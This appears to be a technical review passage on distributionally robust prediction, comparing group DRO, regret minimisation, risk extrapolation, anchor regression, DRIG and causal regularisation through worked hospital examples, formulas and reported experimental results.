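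|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0, 63.7 | 95.1, 88.0 | 93.5, 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9, 47.8 | 92.9, 83.3 | 92.9, 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8, 66.4 | 81.2, 64.8 | 81.4, 77.7 |

Group DRO is 1.4 to 3.5 points less accurate than ERM when the mix of groups stays the same, but 11 to 41 points more accurate when the test data come entirely from each model's worst group.

These gains depended on strong regularisation. A large network can fit every training example, which brings its training loss close to zero in every group, so the ERM model is already nearly optimal for group DRO. With standard settings, both methods classified CelebA's training photographs almost perfectly but scored only 41.1% on the worst group at test time. The near-zero training loss on the worst group was therefore a very poor estimate of the true worst-case risk.

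The two objectives lead to different models only when the network cannot fit everything. Sagawa and colleagues ensured this by stopping training early or by strengthening the usual penalty on squared weights, 1,000-fold for CelebA and 10,000-fold for Waterbirds. Under the stronger penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ERM, which sacrificed the rare group to fit the common ones. (For MultiNLI only early stopping helped.)

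Small groups still generalized poorly. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower at test time than in training, while the largest group's was 1.0 point lower. The researchers therefore gave small groups more influence by adding $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's loss, where $n_k$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

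Upweighting uses fixed weights, whereas the group DRO algorithm adjusts them during training. At each step it increases the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the network using the new weights. Training this way took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that under weak conditions any local solution of group DRO is also a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the groups (small changes to the model have no first-order effect on that loss). If the loss is convex in the parameters, the solution minimises that average. Group DRO can thus be seen as a search for the right training mix, although Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample for neural networks in which no choice of weights leads to the robust solution.

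### Noisy environments and regret

Some environments are noisier than others, and the maximum risk does not distinguish a noisy environment from a badly fitted one. Suppose patients of one type stay 10 days on average at hospital A and 12 at hospital B, and the variance of individual stays is 1 at A and 9 at B. A single prediction of $a$ days has an expected squared error of $1+(a-10)^2$ at A and $9+(a-12)^2$ at B. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two errors. It predicts 12, B's average, with no adjustment towards A's, because B's error is then 9, the lowest it can be, and A's is only 5.

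Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*. If the noise variance in one environment exceeds the error of that environment's best model in each of the other environments, minimising the maximum squared error returns that model. Słowik and Bottou give the example of images from bad cameras, where small gains on those images can come with a massive loss of accuracy everywhere else.

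One remedy is to subtract from each environment's risk the lowest risk that any model in the class attains there. The difference is the model's *regret*:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_k(f)=R_k(f)-\inf_{g}R_k(g).$$

In the example, the regrets are $(a-10)^2$ and $(a-12)^2$, and a prediction of 11 days has the smallest maximum regret. The noise variances do not affect this prediction. Compared with group DRO, A's error falls from 5 to 2 and B's rises from 9 to 10.

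Freni and colleagues prove that the maximum regret over the whole mixture hull again equals the maximum over the training environments. Regret needs a separate proof because the best achievable risk changes with the mixture. A single model for a mixed population can't do better than a separate best model for each part, so the mixture's regret is at most the weighted average of the environments' regrets, and therefore at most the largest of them.

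A regret certificate bounds how much accuracy a hospital loses by using the shared model. It doesn't bound the error itself, which is 10 at hospital B even though the regret there is 1. The modeller also has to estimate the lowest achievable risk in every environment. Słowik and Bottou recommend doing this before any robust training, since no DRO solution can beat the best dedicated model on a given group. If the dedicated model's performance is unacceptable, the modeller needs better data or a better type of model.

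### The hull of conditional means

Under further conditions, minimising the maximum training risk also protects against some distributions outside the mixture hull. For example, the same patients might stay 11 days on average at a hospital C, with a variance of 1. No mixture of A and B matches C, because only the equal mixture has a mean of 11, and its variance is 6. In that mixture, some patients follow A's pattern and others follow B's, whereas every patient at C follows a pattern in between.

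Let $f_k(x)$ be the average outcome in environment $k$ for patients with inputs $x$. Freni and colleagues consider every test environment whose conditional mean is a weighted average $\sum_kq_kf_k(x)$, with the same non-negative weights for all $x$. They build on a result by Wang, Bühlmann and Guo and establish when it holds for each kind of risk. The inputs must have the same distribution $P^X$ in all environments, including the test environment. For regret, the model class must also contain all the weighted averages of the $f_k$. The regret of a model $f$ is then

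$$\mathbb{E}_{P^X}\Big[\Big(\sum_kq_kf_k(X)-f(X)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The regret on a mixture of training environments is a convex function of the weights, so it reaches its maximum when one environment has all the weight. The regret at hospital C therefore cannot exceed the maximum training regret.

For squared error, the noise variance must also be the same everywhere. Otherwise a new hospital could have B's average stays and a noise variance of 20, and every model's error there would be at least 20, whatever its errors in training. The condition on the inputs matters for both kinds of risk. If a new hospital admitted only the patients whose average stays differ most between A and B, a model's regret there could exceed its regret at either training hospital.

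Freni and colleagues apply these ideas to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each. Their main method grows a standard forest, keeps the regions and chooses new constants to minimise the maximum risk across environments, which is a convex problem. In a simulation with three environments, the new constants reduced the maximum squared error from 24.9 to 16.8, close to the lowest possible value of 16.6. The error on the pooled data rose from 12.8 to 13.7. When the environments were identical, the robust forest predicted about as well as the standard one.

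They also tested *magging*, an earlier method that takes a weighted average of models fitted separately to each environment. It did about as well as the robust forest when only the conditional means differed between environments. When the input distributions differed too, magging no longer consistently beat a standard forest, while the robust forest still had the lowest maximum error.

Their real data were 1990 census records on house prices in California's 25 largest counties. They trained each model on 20 counties and recorded its highest error among the other five, repeating this for five regional groups of held-out counties. The robust forest had a lower maximum error than the standard forest in four of the five groups, three times by a statistically significant margin. In the remaining group, its error was 0.653 and the standard forest's was 0.525. With 200 randomly chosen sets of held-out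 counties, the robust forest had the lower maximum error in 126. A held-out county need not lie in the hull of the other 20, so these results are evidence that the method can help somewhat even where its theorem does not apply. A neural network trained with group DRO did worse than the standard forest in all five regional groups, but the two differ in model type as well as objective.

### A correlation outside the training range

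Predicting for a distribution inside the hull is *interpolation*, and predicting for one outside it is *extrapolation*. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, has a simple example in which group DRO interpolates well and extrapolates very badly:

$$X_1:=N_1,\qquad Y:=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2:=c\,Y+N_2.$$

The three noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The coefficient $c$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, but it may take any value at test time, such as −200.

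Consider the linear prediction $aX_1+bX_2$. Substituting the equations gives its squared error:

$$R_c(a,b)=(1-a-bc)^2+(1-bc)^2+b^2.$$

Using $X_1$ alone, with $a=1$ and $b=0$, gives an error of 1 for every value of $c$. Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two training errors, which is lowest at about $a=0.20$ and $b=0.060$, where both equal 0.20. When $c$ is −200, that model's error is about 331. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives a slightly smaller $b$ and an error of about 277 for the same $c$, so robust training makes the test error worse in this case.

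Adding training environments between the original two would not help group DRO. For fixed $a$ and $b$, the error is a convex quadratic in $c$, so it is highest at one end of any range of $c$. Adding an environment with $c=15$ leaves the group DRO model unchanged. Arjovsky explains that a robust solution is a stationary point of some mixture, or positively weighted average, of the training risks. Since $X_2$ is an excellent predictor in every training environment, using it lowers every such average. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports the same limit in a similar example, where robust learning works only between the two training values, and proposes searching for relationships that stay the same in every environment.

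### Risk extrapolation

The change in $c$ between the training environments is a warning that $X_2$ is unreliable, even though both values make it useful. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues act on warnings of this kind in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). Their method, REx, assumes that test environments differ in the same ways as the training environments but possibly by more. The minimax version, MM-REx, replaces the mixture weights with weights that sum to one but may be as low as a chosen number $\lambda_{\min}\le0$:

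$$\max_{\substack{\sum_k\lambda_k=1\\ \lambda_k\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_{k=1}^m\lambda_kR_k(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_kR_k(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{k=1}^mR_k(\theta).$$

The right-hand side follows because the maximum gives every environment the minimum weight and adds the remaining weight to the worst one. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is group DRO. With errors of 10, 12 and 20 and $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$, the weights are −0.5, −0.5 and 2, and the objective is 29. If only the first hospital's error changes, rising from 10 to 12, the objective falls to 28. REx can therefore favour a model that does worse in the easiest environment and no better anywhere else. The rationale is that similar training risks suggest the model doesn't depend on whatever varies between the environments.

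A second version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the training risks directly:

$$\sum_{k=1}^mR_k(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

With $\beta=0$, V-REx is ERM with equal weight on each environment. As $\beta$ grows, or as $\lambda_{\min}$ falls, both versions require the training risks to be equal. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than the other version.

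In Arjovsky's example with two training environments, MM-REx does not improve on group DRO, because the group DRO model already has equal risks in both and extrapolating between them changes nothing. Adding a third environment with $c=15$ makes the risks unequal, since the group DRO model's error is 0.02 there and 0.20 in the other two. A model's error is quadratic in $c$, so it can be equal in all three environments only if it is constant, which requires $b=0$. With a strong enough penalty, REx therefore approaches the model that uses $X_1$ alone. Krueger and colleagues use the same argument to prove that in a linear causal model with all causes of $Y$ observed, equal risks under three distinct interventions on each input force the learned model to have the true causal coefficients.

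### Colored MNIST and its limits

The main demonstration of REx uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The model must classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but because the labels contain deliberate errors, shape alone predicts them with at most 75% accuracy. Green digits have the "high" label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Group DRO trains the model to rely more on colour than shape, since colour alone gives at least 80% accuracy in both training environments.

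| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Model trained without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Two environments are enough here because only the link between colour and label changes, so the test distribution is exactly 8 times the first training distribution minus 7 times the second. With the same weights, the colour-only model's training accuracies of 80% and 90% give a test accuracy of $8\times80-7\times90=10\%$. If a model has equal risk on the two training distributions, it has the same risk on the test distribution. Arjovsky's example has no such relation, because every weighted combination of the distributions for $c=10$ and $c=20$ puts $X_2$ near $10Y$ or $20Y$, and never near $-200Y$.

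REx was hard to tune. The penalty had to increase after the network had learned useful features but before it began to memorise examples, and some of the published results relied on tuning with test data. When tuned using only the training environments in a benchmark version of Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 52.1% and ERM scored 52.0%.

Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, ran a similar experiment on chest X-rays. One of two sources supplied 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases in the training environments, but 10% in the test data. Test accuracy was 52.7% for ERM, 53.0% for group DRO and 57.7% for REx, where guessing would give about 50%. Their method, which penalises differences in the gradients of the risks rather than in the risks themselves, reached 63.1%.

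Negative weights can also produce impossible distributions. Including the Colored MNIST test environment in MM-REx's set requires $\lambda_{\min}=-7$. This setting also allows the opposite weights, −7 on the first environment and 8 on the second, which describe an environment where 160% of green digits are high and −60% are low. Krueger and colleagues call these quasiprobability distributions. The maximum risk over the set is still a valid upper bound for the genuine distributions in it, but an impossible distribution may determine its value. The objective can also become non-convex because it subtracts some risks from others.

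A more serious failure occurs when environments differ in how noisy the outcome is. Suppose that in Arjovsky's example $c$ stays at 10 and only the variance of $N_Y$ changes. The risk of the model that uses $X_1$ alone equals that variance, so it differs between environments and REx penalises it. The prediction $X_2/10$ has the error $N_2/10$, which doesn't involve $N_Y$, so its risk is the same everywhere. REx therefore learns to predict from the effect of $Y$ instead of its cause, and the model predicts poorly if $c$ later changes. Krueger and colleagues derive this result and confirm it in simulations. In one simulation, the average squared error of the estimated coefficients on non-causal inputs was 19.2 for REx and 0.1 for invariant risk minimisation. Subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each risk, a correction similar to the one in regret, did not solve the problem when they tried it.

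Hidden common causes can also make equal risks misleading. In a simulation by Bellot and van der Schaar, the true coefficients were 0 and 1, but REx estimated 0.14 and 0.62.

Theoretical evidence suggests that extrapolation is generally harder than interpolation. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2021) treats the problem as a game in which an adversary keeps presenting new test distributions. It proves that extrapolation can require exponentially more computation than interpolation, and that no method has a better worst-case statistical guarantee than ERM in either task. These results depend on how the paper defines the two tasks, and other restrictions on the adversary might allow stronger guarantees.

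### What the environments have to provide

All these methods need an environment label for every training example, though not for test cases. Labels unrelated to the data do little harm, since the environments are then identical and the objective is the same as ERM's, but they also give no protection. With hospital labels, for example, a model can serve one type of patient badly at every site, and averaging within each hospital hides the high losses. Słowik and Bottou suggest deploying a model experimentally at first and examining its worst errors for groups that the modeller missed.

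Each environment also needs enough data to estimate its risk accurately. If a model has 90% accuracy on a group, an estimate from 56 new examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Splitting a dataset into more environments may cover more kinds of shift, but it leaves fewer examples in each, so chance is more likely to determine which one looks worst. To prove that their method converges to the right answer, Freni and colleagues assume that every environment keeps a fixed share of the data as the total grows.

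Finally, the test distribution must lie in the hull or, for REx, along the lines that extend it. Krueger and colleagues argue that real environments differ in so many ways that a new one will usually fall outside the hull. But Bellot and van der Schaar stress that negative weights extend the set only in directions in which the training environments already differ. If exactly 10% of patients are over 80 at each of three training hospitals, every combination with weights that sum to one also has 10%. A fourth hospital with 20% lies outside both sets, even though its chi-squared divergence from the training data is modest.

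## Sets of shifts defined by a causal model

Group DRO and REx average or extrapolate whole environments. To define a causal shift set, the modeller instead fixes the causal mechanisms and limits the interventions. Most of the theory concerns linear models, where the worst-case risk has an exact formula.

### Additive shifts with a hidden common cause

Kostin and colleagues describe environment $e$ by two equations:

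$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{*\top}X_e+\xi.$$

Each entry of the causal coefficient vector $\beta^*$ is the change in the outcome when one input is raised by one unit and the others are held fixed. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ have mean zero and the same joint distribution in every environment. Only the shift $A_e$ differs between environments, and it is independent of the noise. A hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome makes $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated, as does an effect of the outcome on some of the inputs. Any linear structural causal model reduces to these equations if interventions add to the inputs and do not act directly on the outcome or the hidden variables. An intervention on one input may also shift others, and $A_e$ is the total shift, including these indirect effects.

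A one-input example from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, has this form. To put it in hospital terms, let $X$ be the number of tests that doctors order for a patient, $Y$ the length of stay in days, and $H$ the severity of the illness, which nobody records. All three are deviations from their averages. Two training hospitals supply equal numbers of patients, and one orders a test more than average for everybody ($A=1$) while the other orders one fewer ($A=-1$):

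$$X:=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y:=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

Severity $H$ and the noise terms $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent normal variables with variance 1. Each test adds a day to the stay, so $\beta^*=1$. The combined noise terms $\eta=H+\varepsilon_X$ and $\xi=2H+\varepsilon_Y$ have variances 2 and 5 and covariance 2.

A change in testing policy produces a Y|X shift here. At a hospital with an average policy, patients who have two more tests than average stay four days longer than average. If a hospital orders 1.8 extra tests for everybody, patients with the same number of tests stay only 2.2 days longer, because they are less ill.

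The robustness set needs a limit on the test shift. Kostin and colleagues bound its second moment by a matrix $M$:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{test}}A_{\text{test}}^\top]\preceq M.$$

The sign $\preceq$ means that for every direction $u$ (a weighted combination of the inputs), the mean squared shift along $u$ is at most $u^\top Mu$. A modeller can therefore allow large shifts in some directions and none in others. With one input, $M$ is a number, and $M=5$ allows a uniform shift of up to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ tests. The robustness set contains every distribution of $(X,Y)$ that the two equations can produce under this bound.

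To find the worst case, let $d=\beta^*-\beta$ be the gap between the causal coefficients and the model's. The prediction error is then $d^\top(A+\eta)+\xi$. Squaring it and taking the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big]=d^\top\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]d+d^\top\Sigma_\eta d+2d^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi}+\sigma_\xi^2,$$

where $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance matrix of $\eta$, $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ its covariance with $\xi$, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ the variance of $\xi$. The products of $A$ with the noise average to zero because the two are independent. Only the first term depends on the environment, and its highest value is $d^\top Md$. The robust risk is therefore

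$$R_{\text{rob}}(\beta)=(\beta^*-\beta)^\top(M+\Sigma_\eta)(\beta^*-\beta)+2(\beta^*-\beta)^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi}+\sigma_\xi^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the robust predictor:

$$\beta_{\text{rob}}=\beta^*+(M+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}.$$

In the hospital example this is $1+2/(M+2)$, which falls from 2 towards the causal value of 1 as $M$ grows.

A Wasserstein ball also allows the inputs to shift, but its penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero, whereas the penalty $d^\top Md$ shrinks them towards $\beta^*$. If a hospital actually orders one more test, the stay gets a day longer and an accurate model must predict the extra day, but the stay does not change if a clerk records a test that never took place. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that robustness to random recording errors of limited variance leads to ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards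 zero.

### The stability and the cost of causal coefficients

When $\beta=\beta^*$, the gap $d$ is zero and the prediction error is $\xi$, so the risk is $\sigma_\xi^2$ under every intervention on the inputs, however strong. For any other coefficients, a large enough shift in the direction of $d$ makes the risk arbitrarily high. The causal coefficients are therefore the robust solution when the shifts have no limit.

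Causal predictors are rarely the best choice for limited shifts. The number of tests is evidence of how ill a patient is, which affects the length of stay. The causal predictor adds one day per test and does not use this evidence, which remains useful while the testing policy is close to what it was in training. The table gives each predictor's mean squared error at a new hospital, by the number of extra tests the hospital orders for every patient.

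| Predictor | Slope | 0 tests | 1 test | 1.8 tests | 2.24 tests | 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, $M=0$ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| ERM | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Robust, $M=5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal predictor is less accurate than ERM until the shift exceeds two tests, which is twice the shift at either training hospital. It is less accurate than the predictor for $M=5$ until the shift reaches about 3.5 tests.

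The formula for the robust risk implies that, at the worst shift $M$ allows, the causal predictor's risk exceeds the robust predictor's by $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}^\top(M+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$. In the example, this excess is 2 with no shift, 0.57 at $M=5$ and 0.04 at $M=100$. It is zero for every $M$ when $\eta$ and $\xi$ are uncorrelated. If the hospitals recorded severity and used it as a second input, ERM with plenty of data would find the causal coefficients, and robustness to changes in testing policy would not reduce test accuracy.

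The causal predictor's error is also stable only under interventions on the inputs. Suppose a new hospital has an average testing policy but patients whose illness is one unit more severe. The causal predictor's error rises from 5 to 9, while ERM's rises from 3.22 to 5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar example, in which the causal predictor had a higher error than ERM at every size of shift in the hidden variable.

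### Anchor regression

The robust predictor depends on $\beta^*$ and on the covariances of unobserved noise. Kostin and colleagues point out that training data usually don't determine these quantities, and that the robust risk can be computed only for certain combinations of training and test shifts. Anchor regression uses one such combination, enlarging the shifts between the training environments by a chosen factor.

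An *anchor* is an observed variable that influences the system and that no other variable in the model influences, such as the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. Let $r=Y-b^\top X$ be the prediction error for coefficients $b$, and let $P_Ar$ be the part of it that a linear function of the anchor predicts. If the anchor is a hospital label and all variables have mean zero overall, $P_Ar$ is each hospital's average error. Anchor regression minimises

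$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-P_Ar)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ar)^2\big].$$

At $\gamma=1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ERM. At $\gamma=0$ it ignores differences between the hospitals' average errors. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, it approaches instrumental-variables regression, which estimates the coefficients using only the variation that the anchor explains. In the hospital example these three settings give slopes of 1.67, 2 and 1, and $\gamma=5$ gives the predictor for $M=5$. To fit the model, one multiplies the differences between the hospitals' averages by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaves the differences between patients within each hospital unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares on the altered data.

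The main theorem covers a wider class of shifts than those on the inputs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues start from a linear model of inputs, outcome and hidden variables,

$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}=B\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon+KA,$$

where $B$ holds the causal effects among the variables, $K$ holds the effects of the anchor, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $A$. Replacing $KA$ with a shift $v$ produces a test distribution. They prove that for every $b$, the anchor regression objective equals the highest squared error over the shifts in

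$$C^\gamma=\big\{v:\ vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,K\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,K^\top\big\}.$$

The proof starts by solving the model, which shows that the prediction error is a weighted sum $w^\top(\varepsilon+KA)$, with weights $w$ that depend on $b$ and $B$. The first term of the objective is the average of $(w^\top\varepsilon)^2$, which no shift changes. The average of $(P_Ar)^2$ is $w^\top K\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]K^\top w$. In a test distribution, $(w^\top v)^2$ replaces this average, and its maximum over $C^\gamma$ is $\gamma$ times the training value.

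The set thus contains only shifts in directions in which the anchor already moves the system, up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as those in training. ERM is the case $\gamma=1$, so it is optimal against shifts as large as those in its training data. Test data typically lack the anchor variable, as *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) notes, but the fitted model predicts from $X$ alone and doesn't need it.

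Anchor regression drops the assumption, made in ordinary instrumental-variables regression, that the anchor affects the outcome only through the inputs. If the training hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are, the anchor affects $H$, and $C^\gamma$ contains combined shifts in policy and severity. The guarantee still holds, but the data may no longer determine the causal coefficients, and anchor regression may not recover them even with a very large $\gamma$.

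The parameter $\gamma$ can also be interpreted without a causal model. If the inputs, outcome and anchor are jointly normal, the method minimises a quantile of the expected squared error across anchor values, and $\gamma$ determines which quantile. Setting $\gamma=3.84$ minimises the 95th percentile.

A modeller can check whether there is a trade-off by comparing the coefficients at $\gamma=0$ with those in the limit of very large $\gamma$. If they are the same, every value in between also gives those coefficients. Under some further conditions, the model's error is then the same for all shifts in the directions that the anchor covers.

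### More directions from changes in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences between averages. Suppose two hospitals order the same number of tests on average, but the number varies much more from doctor to doctor at one of them. If the average outcomes are also equal, $P_Ar$ is zero for every model, and anchor regression is the same as ERM for any $\gamma$.

*Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients* (DRIG), the method that Shen and colleagues propose, uses differences in variance as well. It assumes a reference environment, numbered 0, where the interventions are weakest. Let $\varepsilon^e$ be the noise in environment $e$ with any intervention included, and let $S^e=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]$. The assumption is that $S^0\preceq S^e$ for every $e$. With $R_e(b)$ for the squared error in environment $e$ and weights $\omega_e$ that sum to one, DRIG minimises

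$$R_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big(R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big).$$

At $\gamma=0$ this is ERM on the reference environment alone, and at $\gamma=1$ it is ERM on the weighted pool of all environments. Larger values extrapolate affinely, with fixed weights. With one other environment, equal weights and $\gamma=5$, the objective is $2.5R_1-1.5R_0$. Unlike REx's objective, DRIG's is always convex for $\gamma\ge1$, because of the assumption about the reference environment.

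The name comes from the limit of very large $\gamma$, where the weighted average of the risks' gradients must equal the gradient in the reference environment. The causal coefficients satisfy this condition if the interventions affect neither the outcome nor the hidden variables. They are the only solution if the interventions also affect every input, in all directions.

The test distribution follows the same equations with a new noise term $v$. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimises the worst-case error over

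$$C_{\text{DRIG}}^\gamma=\Big\{v:\ \mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\preceq S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S^e-S^0)\Big\}.$$

If the noise interventions are additive, the corresponding bound for anchor regression is $\sum_e\omega_e\big(S^e+(\gamma-1)\mu^e\mu^{e\top}\big)$, where $\mu^e$ is the average of $\varepsilon^e$. Here $\gamma$ affects only the terms built from the averages, and each matrix $\mu^e\mu^{e\top}$ has rank at most one. With one shifted environment and ten inputs, raising $\gamma$ therefore enlarges the set in only one direction, whereas DRIG's set can grow in all ten if the variances of all ten inputs change. For the same reason, DRIG may need only two environments to find the causal coefficients, while methods that rely on averages need at least as many environments as inputs.

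An example by Shen and colleagues has one input with a causal coefficient of 2. In the reference environment, the two noise terms each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. A second environment adds a random shift to the input, with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so its mean square is 1.25. The robust predictor's coefficient is then $2+0.5/(1+M)$, and each method corresponds to a value of $M$. In the last column, the training shift has mean 0.1 and the same variance.

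| Method | Mean squared shift covered | Slope | Shift covered, mean 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, reference only | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |
| ERM, pooled | 0.63 | 2.31 | 0.51 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.13 | 2.24 | 0.53 |
| Group DRO | 1.25 | 2.22 | 1.01 |
| DRIG, $\gamma=5$ | 3.13 | 2.12 | 2.53 |
| Causal coefficient | no limit | 2.00 | no limit |

When the averages barely differ, anchor regression is almost the same as pooled ERM. Group DRO covers shifts up to the strength of the strongest one in training and has no parameter to extend that range. In a second version of the example, the interventions also affect the outcome. The causal coefficient's error then grows with the strength of the shift, and DRIG has a clear advantage over the other methods.

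### Experiments on cells and intensive-care patients

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in single human cells from a retinal cell line. The experimenters had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to intervene on one gene at a time. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data were 11,485 cells without an intervention, which served as the reference environment, and ten sets of 100 to 500 cells, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes.

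The test environments had interventions on other genes, which the model did not observe. Out of hundreds of these environments, the researchers kept the 50 on which ERM fitted to the reference environment had the highest errors. Across these 50, DRIG's worst error fell as $\gamma$ rose and was fairly stable above about 5. Anchor regression improved in the same way but generally had a higher worst error, and group DRO did worse than either.

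Picking the hardest cases for the baseline favours any method that departs from it. Shen and colleagues also looked at individual test environments. In some, the error fell steadily as $\gamma$ rose, and in others it fell and then rose. In environments that were probably close to the reference, the error only rose, so any robustness reduced accuracy there.

The other experiment predicted a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care. The 31 inputs included laboratory results, age, weight and indicators of missing values. The training data were 784 patients from hospitals in four regions of the United States, with each region as one environment, and the test data were 67 patients from a hospital in Boston. DRIG had a clearly lower test error than anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on pooled ERM. No region met the condition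 for a reference environment, so the main theorem does not apply here. I expect the ranking of methods to be uncertain because the test set is small and comes from a single hospital.

### Nonlinear models through learned representations

Gene activity and images rarely follow linear equations. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) assumes that the outcome and a few latent variables $\phi^*(X)$, which are nonlinearly related to the observed inputs, follow a linear causal model. Interventions are additive shifts to the latent variables and the outcome.

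They first train an autoencoder, in which one neural network (the encoder) compresses the inputs into a few numbers and another (the decoder) reconstructs the inputs from them. An extra term in the loss pushes the encoded data in each environment towards a normal distribution. They then apply DRIG to the encoded data. The encoder needs to recover the latent variables only up to an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch and mix them, because a linear model fitted afterwards can compensate for these changes.

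The worst-case set is DRIG's set in the latent space, again with a strength $\gamma$. Sola and colleagues prove that if the noise and the test shift have elliptical distributions, such as the normal, the resulting model has the lowest worst-case error of any function of the inputs with finite mean square. The proof also requires that the shift's average effect on the outcome pass through the latent variables. All of this depends on the encoder having recovered the latent variables, which known theorems guarantee only under further conditions on the decoder and on the distribution of those variables. A shift that is additive in the latent space may also be hard to describe in terms of the original inputs, which makes it harder to judge whether the set contains realistic changes.

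In a simulation with two latent variables and ten inputs, Sola and colleagues compared their method with neural networks trained by ERM and by invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to protect against arbitrarily strong shifts. IRM did worse than ERM, and they suggest that the limited strength of the test shifts may explain this. This result is consistent with the linear case, where the causal coefficients are conservative. Their method did not get noticeably worse when the test distribution was not elliptical. On the single-cell data, it generally had lower errors than both alternatives, particularly at higher values of $\gamma$, and its performance levelled off when $\gamma$ was above about 10. Those data did not clearly show how many latent variables to use.

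### Causal regularisation from second moments

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model linear but removes the need for a causal model or a reference environment. It uses two training environments and describes each by the average products of its variables: $G_e=\mathbb{E}[X_eX_e^\top]$, $Z_e=\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e]$ and the mean square of the outcome. A linear model's mean squared error in an environment depends only on these averages and the model's coefficients.

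They look for coefficients $\bar\beta$ at which the difference between the two environments' risks is stationary. These solve

$$(G_1-G_2)\,\bar\beta=Z_1-Z_2.$$

In the additive-shift model, $Z_e=G_e\beta^*+\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$. The hidden-confounding term $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ is the same in both environments and cancels in $Z_1-Z_2$, so $\bar\beta$ is the causal coefficient vector whenever $G_1-G_2$ is invertible. Without such a model, $\bar\beta$ often still exists but may not have a causal meaning. In one of the paper's simulations, an intervention also shifts the outcome, and $\bar\beta$ is about $(0.44,-0.92)$ while the causal coefficients are $(1,0)$.

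Let $G_\Delta^+$ be the matrix $G_1-G_2$ with its negative eigenvalues made positive. This step makes the reference environment unnecessary, since it no longer matters which environment varies more in a given direction. The penalty is

$$R_\Delta^+(\beta)=(\beta-\bar\beta)^\top G_\Delta^+(\beta-\bar\beta).$$

Write $\Omega_P$ for the matrix of all average products of inputs and outcome under a distribution $P$, and $\Omega_\Delta^+$ for the matrix that gives the penalty in the same way that $\Omega_P$ gives the risk. The robustness set and its worst-case risk are

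$$C_\gamma=\Big\{P:\ \Omega_P\preceq\tfrac12(\Omega_1+\Omega_2)+\tfrac\gamma2\,\Omega_\Delta^+\Big\},$$

$$\sup_{P\in C_\gamma}R_P(\beta)=\tfrac12\big(R_1(\beta)+R_2(\beta)\big)+\tfrac\gamma2R_\Delta^+(\beta).$$

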